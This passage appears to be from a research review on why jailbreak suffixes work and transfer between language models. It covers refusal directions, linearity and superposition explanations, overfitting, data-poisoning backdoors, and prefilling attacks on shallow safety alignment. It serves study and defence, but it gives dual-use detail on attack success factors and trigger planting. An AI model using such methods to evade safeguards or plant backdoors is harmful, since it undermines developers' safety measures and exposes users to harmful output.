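- **Semantic similarity** is how close the new request is in meaning to the one the suffix was built on.
- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the request's activation, without a suffix, extends along the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is how much that value drops when the suffix is added.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

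For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). If a request's activation is (3, 1) without a suffix and (1, 2) with one, its refusal connectivity is 3, the suffix push is 2 and the orthogonal shift is 1.

Semantic similarity turned out to matter little. It explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model, so a suffix built on a request about fraud is not much more likely to work on other requests about fraud. Ball and colleagues put the other three quantities into one regression for each model:

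| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds of success when its quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their average. Raising push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2.

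Suffix push is the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity matters more. Orthogonal shift has a small effect whose sign varies between models. When Ball and colleagues tested refusal connectivity on its own, it had a clear effect only on Vicuna. Connectivity minus push is the value along the refusal direction once the suffix is in place, which makes this result less odd. Together, the two quantities measure how close the model is to refusing just before it answers, so they should be expected to predict the answer. The regression still shows only a correlation, and an attacker can't compute the push without running the model on the request and suffix together.

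Ball and colleagues' interventions had much weaker effects than the regressions might suggest. They had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways. Versions with lower refusal connectivity were easier to attack, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with more push, which raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. Favouring orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 successes to 53. Both gains are for the best of six settings, and the strongest settings did worse than no change.

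### Early reports of transfer and later failures

The belief that suffixes transfer widely comes mainly from Zou and colleagues. They built one suffix on four open models, two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried it on 388 new requests to commercial models. It worked on 47.4% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 29.1% with GPT-4, but only 1.8% with Claude 2. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked raised the three rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. Searching longer sometimes made transfer worse, because the suffix became too specific to the models used to build it.

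Meade and colleagues ran the search on the same source models, built three suffixes for each combination, and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

Those three are among six models in the study whose developers had used preference training for safety. Building suffixes on these six models did not help either. Suffixes failed to transfer in either direction even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13-billion-weight version. Suffixes built on the larger version itself raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

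Models that had learned to refuse only by fine-tuning on example answers were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues made one such model by training the base Llama 2 7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, it looked almost as safe as the chat model, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of requests across five collections. But the search found effective suffixes for it within the first few rounds. A model's refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists suffixes.

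Whether preference training made the difference is less clear. Meta also put Llama-2-7B-Chat through repeated rounds of attack by human testers and trained it on what they found, so the amount of safety training may matter as much as the type. Working suffixes may still exist where the searches failed, since Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours. In *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, the best of 50 suffixes built on a Llama 2 model worked on 92% of harmful requests to that model.

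The reported transfer rates differ enormously, even for the same target:

| Study | Source model | Target | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-3.5 | One suffix | 47.4% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-3.5 | Any of several suffixes | 86.6% |
| *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks* | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | One suffix out of a set of 50 | 50% |
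| Jeong and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 | One suffix | 3.1% |
| Jeong and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o | One suffix | 0% |
| Meade and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average increase over three suffixes | 0 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from how many suffixes the researchers tried. Suffixes from the same search vary widely in how often they work. When Meade and colleagues built three on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on new requests to that model, the best worked on 59.7% and the average was 38.0%. The best result from 50 suffixes fairly describes what a persistent attacker can achieve, but the attacker has to query the target to find out which suffix is best. An average over three is closer to what a single attempt would achieve.

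Measured success rates also depend on how success is defined. Meade and colleagues judged success with a model trained to recognise harmful text. When they returned to the earlier conditions, in which any answer without a listed refusal phrase counts as a success, they got rates similar to Zou and colleagues' on four open models. Under that rule they also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. The two papers' findings are therefore consistent, and Meade and colleagues mainly added harder targets and a stricter test.

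The choice of requests may explain a little more. Zou and colleagues' collection is repetitive, with 25 requests containing the word "bomb", while Meade and colleagues used a more varied subset of 50. Ball and colleagues found that many suffixes worked on some requests but almost none worked on others, so a different selection can change the success rate considerably.

Companies can also change a commercial model without announcing it, which Meade and colleagues gave as a reason for concentrating on open models. This may partly explain why Jeong and colleagues' ordinary suffix had a success rate of only 3.1% on GPT-3.5, with the same 388 requests that Zou and colleagues had used. When Jeong and colleagues spread the tokens through the prompt, the rate rose to 50.8%. Spreading the tokens raised the rate to only 1.8% on GPT-4o and 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

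Attacks can still transfer to newer models, despite those low figures. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) added a term to the search that directly suppresses what they call the model's safety feature, and reported transfer rates of 90% on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4o. Ordinary greedy coordinate gradient affects refusal only indirectly, so a failure to transfer may be due to the search method as much as the target model.

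### Similar models share weaknesses

Even with the same method and counting rule, transfer depends on which two models are involved. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a general pattern among 20 open models. They made 10,329 adversarial inputs by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten answers per input from each model.

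To compare two models, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and, in each model, found the 100 prompts whose activations were closest to those of each prompt. Two models are similar if most prompts have largely the same neighbours in both. The researchers then tested how well an input's average score on one model predicted whether at least one of ten answers from the other would be harmful. It predicted this well for every pair of very similar models, but well for some dissimilar pairs and poorly for others.

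Similar models might simply have had similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity themselves. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in some of its own earlier refusals so that it would go on refusing. It never saw how the other model answered a harmful request. The two models became more similar, and attacks built on the imitator transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is causal evidence that imitation increases transfer. Greater similarity is the likely reason, although the training may have changed the imitator in other ways as well. (A related explanation, first proposed for image classifiers, is that different networks learn the same fragile patterns from their data.)

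The result may also help explain why, in the early reports, suffixes built largely on Vicuna worked so much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it imitates OpenAI's models.

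## Are language models vulnerable because they are too linear?

The best-known explanation of adversarial inputs comes from research on images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attackers can fool neural networks because the networks are too linear, meaning that their output changes almost in proportion to their input. Searches for trigger sequences also use a linear approximation of the loss to estimate the effect of swapping a token, which raises the question of whether the same explanation holds for text.

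### How tiny changes add up

The argument starts from the limited precision of digital images, which usually have 8 bits per pixel and discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer if no pixel changes by more than a very small amount, ε.

Now take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the score becomes

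w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

The attacker controls only the last term. Each product wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and is as big as the limit allows, which makes the product ε|wᵢ|. Over n inputs, the score shifts by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight.

If ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1, the shift is 1 with 1,000 inputs and 100 with 100,000, although no single input changes by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and each change is +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the typical shift is εm√n, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 inputs and 0.3 for 100,000. In a linear model, crafted changes therefore shift the output far more than random changes of the same size.

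To get from linear classifiers to neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues add the premise that networks behave almost linearly too. Designers choose nearly linear parts because they make a network easier to train. A common one, the ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If the whole network is close to linear around an image, the gradient of the loss can take the place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

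η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. A maxout network, which consists of linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. After training on images with random noise, the maxout network still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the altered images.

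"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports an attack on an RBF network, a strongly non-linear model that is confident only about inputs close to a learned centre. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary images. This fits the linear explanation, though the RBF network was a weak classifier to begin with. Stronger models built with enough of this non-linearity to resist attack made many errors even on their own training data.

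A single step along the gradient can raise the loss a great deal even if the loss is far from linear, so the success of this method is weaker evidence that models are too linear than it looks.

### Is a network linear around an image?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the premise directly. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions within which its output is exactly linear. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region into another.

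Sotoudeh and Thakur found that lines from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crossed many linear regions. In one set of normally trained networks, the median line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The researchers also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, because the crossings would matter little if the slope hardly changed from region to region. On average, the gradients differed by more than 250%. In networks trained to resist attack, the lines crossed up to five times fewer regions than in ordinary networks, so the more robust networks were also more linear.

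These results contradict the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but networks still seem to be linear enough for a gradient to be useful to an attacker. A difference of 250% could mean that the gradient grew rather than changed direction, and growth alone wouldn't affect the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the sign of each number in the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues had also plotted one network's class scores for a single digit as they increased ε. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This evidence doesn't show that linearity is why there are wrong answers so close to the original image.

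### Does the number of inputs matter?

The shift εmn grows with n, but Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score of the unaltered image also grows with n. The shift therefore need not become larger relative to the score. If the score rises from 5 with 1,000 inputs to 500 with 100,000, and the shift rises from 1 to 100, the shift is a fifth of the score in both cases.

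They checked this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable, by constructing a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. In every image, one half was random noise and the other half was entirely black or entirely white, depending on the class. The classifier learned to ignore the noisy half. To change how it classifies a black image, an attacker has to lighten the black half to at least mid-grey, and a person would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

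Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The boundary between two classes can tilt along a direction in which images hardly vary with little loss of accuracy, because few images lie where the tilt changes the classification. But the tilted boundary runs close to all the images, so a small step in that direction crosses it. In one of their calculations, the data varies a thousand times less in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt.

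### Useful but fragile patterns

A large number of inputs can still matter indirectly, because it lets a classifier be accurate even when each input carries very little evidence. Suppose every input averages +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, plus random noise fifty times as large. A classifier that adds up 1,000 such inputs is right 74% of the time, and one that adds up 100,000 is practically always right. If an attacker moves every input by 0.03 towards the other class, accuracy falls to 38% with 1,000 inputs and to about 0.1% with 100,000. The attack is 1.5 times as strong as the evidence in both cases, as Tanay and Griffin's objection implies, but only the larger classifier goes from almost perfect to almost always wrong.

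In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that real image datasets are full of "non-robust features". These patterns predict the right label on ordinary images, but a small change to an image can make them point to the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with ones that people would recognise, such as ears or a tail.

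To test this, they slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class. They relabelled each image with that class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on the mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

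The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a stricter version, where every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible content would lower its accuracy.

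Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the patterns that an attack-resistant network relied on. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was fairly resistant to attack. Only the data had changed, so the near-linearity of a network's parts cannot be the whole explanation for its vulnerability.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether shared fragile patterns explain why attacks transfer by training five types of network on the relabelled images. Attacks on the original network transferred more often to the types that learned more from these images.

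Research groups that doubted these findings later replicated and extended them, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, citing a critic who constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit any useful pattern.

### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its activations. A layer with 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if it lets the directions overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. The price is interference. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

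reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the feature's true strength, the v's are the directions, and the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary inputs most features are off, so the sum is small. An attacker can switch on many at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 and the attacker raises each one by 0.1, the reading rises by 1. This is the same arithmetic as εmn, with stored features in place of pixels.

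Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small linear networks that had to represent several classes in a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the classes took directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. In layers with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. All of these networks were linear, so the difference came from overlap between the classes' directions.

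The attacks could also be predicted from how the networks' features overlapped. The predicted and actual changes to the input had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another when the training data left the networks free to arrange their features differently, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly identical arrangements.

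The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer at the end of image classifiers and compared the overlaps there with the attacks that worked. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8% with the wider layer, when it should have risen much more if overlap in that layer were the main weakness. Other weaknesses, perhaps including overlaps in earlier layers, must have remained. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

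Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In small networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They could not control superposition or measure it directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they relied on an indirect sign. A separate tool for extracting features reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately than those of the standard version. This is consistent with their explanation, but it shows at most that robustness affects superposition in a real network, not that superposition affects robustness.

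Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as a refinement of the linear one. Linearity lets an attacker use gradients, and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive. They expect the same to apply to large language models but haven't tested it.

### Removing the restriction to tokens

Text does not allow the tiny, independent changes that the linear argument assumes. Each token embedding in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token suffix has 81,920. An attacker who could adjust each number freely would be in much the same position as someone attacking an image, but a real attacker can only choose 20 entries from a table of about 128,000 tokens. If embeddings pointed in random directions, the best token in the table would shift a linear score by only about 7% as much as a freely chosen vector of the same length. Real embeddings aren't random, so this figure is only a rough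 guide.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much easier an attack becomes without this restriction. Fort added an optimised list of numbers directly to the embeddings of the first few tokens to try to make the model produce an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence the attack could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of embeddings attacked. Changing one embedding could force about 24 tokens in a model with 70 million weights and over 100 in models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion.

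When Fort replaced whole tokens in the smallest of these models instead, controlling each output token took about 8 to 12 input tokens. Attacking the embeddings was therefore some 200 to 300 times as effective per position, mostly because an embedding contains much more information. In this model, an embedding has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, whereas choosing a token from the vocabulary provides about 16 bits. The two attacks were much closer when measured per bit, with each bit of output taking about 22 bits of embedding or 8 to 12 bits of token choice to control.

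Fort concluded that vulnerability depends on how much of the input an attacker controls compared with how much of the output they want to dictate. Like Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, this hypothesis emphasises large n, but it doesn't require the network to be linear. The proportional growth is between the lengths of the attack and the output, so it isn't evidence about the shape of the loss. Fort also put no limit on the size of the added numbers, so the experiment didn't test whether tiny changes add up. The attack needed a fairly steady 15 to 25 embedding bits per output bit within one family of models, but the figure reached 49 in another model.

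An attacker who can only type text cannot alter embeddings directly. Systems that accept images, or that retrieve documents and pass them to the model as activations, are at greater risk because an outsider may control the pixel values or activations.

### How reliable is the straight-line estimate for tokens?

The straight-line estimate gets worse with distance from the current token, so *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make a model malfunction, considers only nearby replacements. Greedy coordinate gradient checks the real loss instead.

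Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, ran greedy coordinate gradient on Gemma 2 2B to find text that strongly activates one internal feature. Its success depended heavily on the starting text, and parallel searches often ended with very different losses. Unreliable gradient estimates could cause this, but so could searches getting stuck where no single token swap helps. Their own method still uses gradients for about half of its rounds of swaps, and uses the model's own token predictions for the rest.

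Greedy coordinate gradient can work with a rough estimate of the gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the exact gradient with a prediction based on the model's activations. The method still chooses the final swap by its real loss, so the prediction only has to produce a shortlist with some good candidates.

Language models can also be vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. BEAST, a 2024 attack, extends a prompt with tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeps the versions with the lowest loss. CatAttack uses another language model to write the misleading sentences.

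For text, the linear account mainly describes how some searches save computation. It doesn't explain the weakness itself well, because its central premise is that the input changes only slightly and escapes notice, whereas a suffix replaces whole tokens and usually doesn't need to escape notice. Something close to linear behaviour does matter inside the model, where moving the activations along the refusal direction makes refusal more or less likely. That fits the idea that features are directions, but a model could have such directions without being unusually linear. To show that linearity causes the vulnerability, researchers would have to train language models that differ in little besides their linearity and attack them all in the same way, which none of these studies did.

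## Does overfitting make a model easier to attack?

When a model overfits, or learns accidents of its training data, its loss on held-out data (which it never trained on) usually starts to rise while its training loss keeps falling. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, blame overfitting both for language models' sensitivity to adversarial inputs and for the small amount of poisoned data that can make them unsafe. This combines several separate claims, and the evidence for some of them comes from image classifiers:

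| Claim | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Fitting the training data too closely makes a model easier to attack | Image classifiers and mathematical models |
| Training on adversarial inputs itself overfits | Image classifiers |
| Memorising rare text lets a model learn a backdoor from a few examples | Language models, mostly indirectly |
| Safety training teaches a shortcut that attackers can get around | Language models, directly |

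### Fitting the training data too closely

A classifier can have enough data to be accurate but far too little to resist attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a simple problem with two classes. Each example has d features, and each feature's average in one class is the negative of its average in the other, with random noise added. At the noise level they chose, one training example is enough for an error rate of 1%. Resisting an attacker who can change every feature by up to ε takes roughly ε²√d examples, and no learning algorithm can do it with fewer than about ε²√d / log d.

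For example, suppose data has 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise five times as large. A simple classifier can use a single training example as its weights. For a new example of the same class, the score averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right. But the weights are mostly that one training example's noise. This noise largely cancels out on ordinary data, but an attacker who moves every feature by 0.5 in the worst direction lowers the score by about 20,000 and makes nearly every answer wrong. If the classifier averages 100 training examples instead, most of the noise disappears from the weights. The same attack lowers the score by only about 5,000, and nearly every answer is still right.

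The effect depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which nearly every pixel is black or white, as in images of handwritten digits. On such data, a classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white needs no more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy.

Fitting wrong labels causes a different problem. If a network has learned to label a particular cat photograph "dog", an attacker can fool it by altering similar cat photographs to look more like that one. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that a few wrong labels can expose most of the data to this attack. Suppose images fall into 100 equally common clusters and 1% of training labels are wrong. By their formula, about 76,000 training examples give a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. An attacker who can move an image anywhere within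 its cluster can then fool any classifier that fits all the training labels. More training data makes this worse because it adds mislabelled examples for the attacker to aim for.

In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, networks that fitted all their training labels became more vulnerable as the share of wrong labels rose. Networks trained to resist attack did not fit some of the wrong labels in standard image collections. But removing wrong labels wasn't enough to make ordinary networks robust, and Sanyal and colleagues note that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorising wrong labels alone would make them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that mistakes by human labellers do less harm than the same number of random ones.

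Overfitting can't be the whole explanation even for images. Szegedy and colleagues made altered images that also fooled networks trained on different data, and Ilyas and colleagues found fragile patterns that predict the right label on new photographs. Neither would happen if the weaknesses came only from accidents of one training set.

There is little evidence from language models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that screen prompts for safety. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91% of prompts from public collections but only 34% of 145 new prompts. It may have overfitted to the public collections, or its training data may have included some of those prompts. The new prompts could also be harder, though another filter's accuracy was only about 6 percentage points lower on them. The result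 suggests that scores on public benchmarks may be misleading, but it doesn't show that closer fitting makes a model easier to attack. To test that, researchers would have to compare versions of one model that fit their training data more and less closely.

### Overfitting during adversarial training

In adversarial training, a network learns to give the right answers to inputs altered to fool it. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, it learned to classify nearly all the training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

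Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, followed this gap over the course of training. They reduced the size of the training steps after 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 data. The error rate on attacked test images soon fell to 43.2%, but then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images went on falling. Ordinary image classifiers rarely behave like this, and developers usually train them for as long as possible. The same thing happened on three other image collections:

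| Image collection | Largest change per pixel | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

With early stopping, which means ending training at the model's best point, the standard method matched TRADES, a newer method with a published error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. TRADES also got worse when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, reaching 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress in adversarial training therefore came from when researchers stopped training. Rice and colleagues chose the best point by its test error, which makes the early-stopping results look slightly better than they should. Other standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping, except that adding unlabelled images sometimes helped.

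*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a possible mechanism in a simplified network that learns from a more robust one. When an example contains no pattern the network can learn, the error on it persists and keeps producing gradients, which build up until the network memorises the example's noise.

For language models, *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) gives a more encouraging theoretical result. In a simplified transformer, defending against suffixes 100 times as long requires training on suffixes only about 10 times as long. But the result is about the length of the attack, so it doesn't settle whether language models lose robustness if developers train them for too long.

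### Memorisation and backdoors

A model may learn a backdoor from only a few poisoned examples. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows how this can happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a linear spam filter has one input that is zero in every genuine email. The weight on that input has no effect on genuine email, so training can set it to any value. An attacker adds spam in which the input is 1, labelled "not spam", and the filter fits these examples by giving the input a large weight. Manoj and Blum call this spare room "memorisation capacity" and prove that, in their setting, it determines whether a backdoor is possible.

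Language models memorise a good deal of their training text before they overfit in the usual sense, which is when perplexity on held-out text begins to rise. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it as the most likely next token in the training text. Larger models generally memorised more before they began to overfit. The measure overstates memorisation because it includes tokens that a model could predict from general knowledge. Still, a model may already have memorised poisoned text while its held-out loss is falling.

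Tirumala and colleagues also found that a small model memorised faster when each training example began with its own unique identifier. A rare backdoor trigger could aid memorisation in a similar way, although they didn't test poisoned data.

Some poisoning does depend on memorisation. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) concerns backdoors whose output is a long, exact string. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted secret prompt-and-answer pairs in a model with 360 million weights. Putting the secret itself in the training data worked best, but the model could also learn a secret without memorising the pair, from crafted texts that didn't simply repeat the prompt and answer together.

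Other results are hard to explain as memorisation of particular strings. Hu and colleagues tested their file-path backdoor on paths from the poisoned data and on held-out paths. After instruction tuning, one version of the attack on their largest model succeeded 92.2% of the time on the poisoned-data paths and 92.0% of the time on the held-out ones, so the model had learned to recognise a kind of path.

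*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest counterexample. The researchers told a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in response to requests that included the name Michael. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written in response to requests with other names or no name, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer without the added lists had no effect, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to 4% at most.

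Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. Suppose the model predicts whether to use German as

German = a × (number task) + b × (Michael)

In the poisoned data, the number task and Michael always appear together, so the examples only show that their weights, a and b, should add up to about 1. Training tends to give most of the weight to a, the number task, so the model answers an ordinary question from Michael in English. The added clean lists contain the number task without Michael or the German influence, which pushes a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1. The model learns the backdoor from the contrast between the poisoned and clean examples.

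In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted chosen texts up to 256 times into pretraining data. Models memorised a text repeated the same number of times less well when they trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Memorisation of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. If backdoors were only memorised text, a larger corpus should require more poisoned samples, yet *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number hardly changes. The two studies measured different behaviour, so both results can be right. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) proposes testing this more directly by planting triggers of different lengths and rarity and comparing how well a model learns them.

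Developers couldn't simply stop models learning from rare examples, because some rare examples are useful. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, calculate the trade-off in a simplified model that puts a cap, τ, on the influence of any example. Raising the cap reduces the error from ignoring rare clean data, in proportion to τ^(−β), but increases the effect of the poison, in proportion to ετ^γ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. With the cap that balances the two, the loss on clean data increases by an amount proportional to

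ε^(2β/(β+γ))

If β and γ are both 1, doubling the poison doubles the damage. The theory concerns general loss of quality, not backdoors.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Safety training can fit its examples in a way that works on ordinary requests but fails when an answer begins with unexpected words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

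Most of the effect of safety training comes from those openings. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. They also compared the safety-trained and base models' token probabilities at each point in a set of harmful answers, and found that they differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

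The chance of a harmful answer is the chance of its first token multiplied by the chance of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8, which gives 0.4. Safety training can cut this to 0.0008 by lowering the chance of the first token to 0.001, without changing the chance of the rest. If an attacker then supplies the first token, the chance of the rest is still 0.8. Training rarely corrects this, because people don't write examples that begin to comply and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal produces no harmful continuations to penalise.

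An attack called prefilling exploits the weakness by writing the start of the model's answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. To repair the model, Qi and colleagues trained it to refuse 256 harmful requests, half the time after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in harmless requests to preserve its other abilities.

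| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix search, Zou and colleagues' requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Suffix search, Qi and colleagues' requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Changing the shortcut changed the success rates, which is good evidence that it contributes to the weakness. The shortcut explains prefilling attacks better than suffix attacks, which still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues had also found that most suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening.

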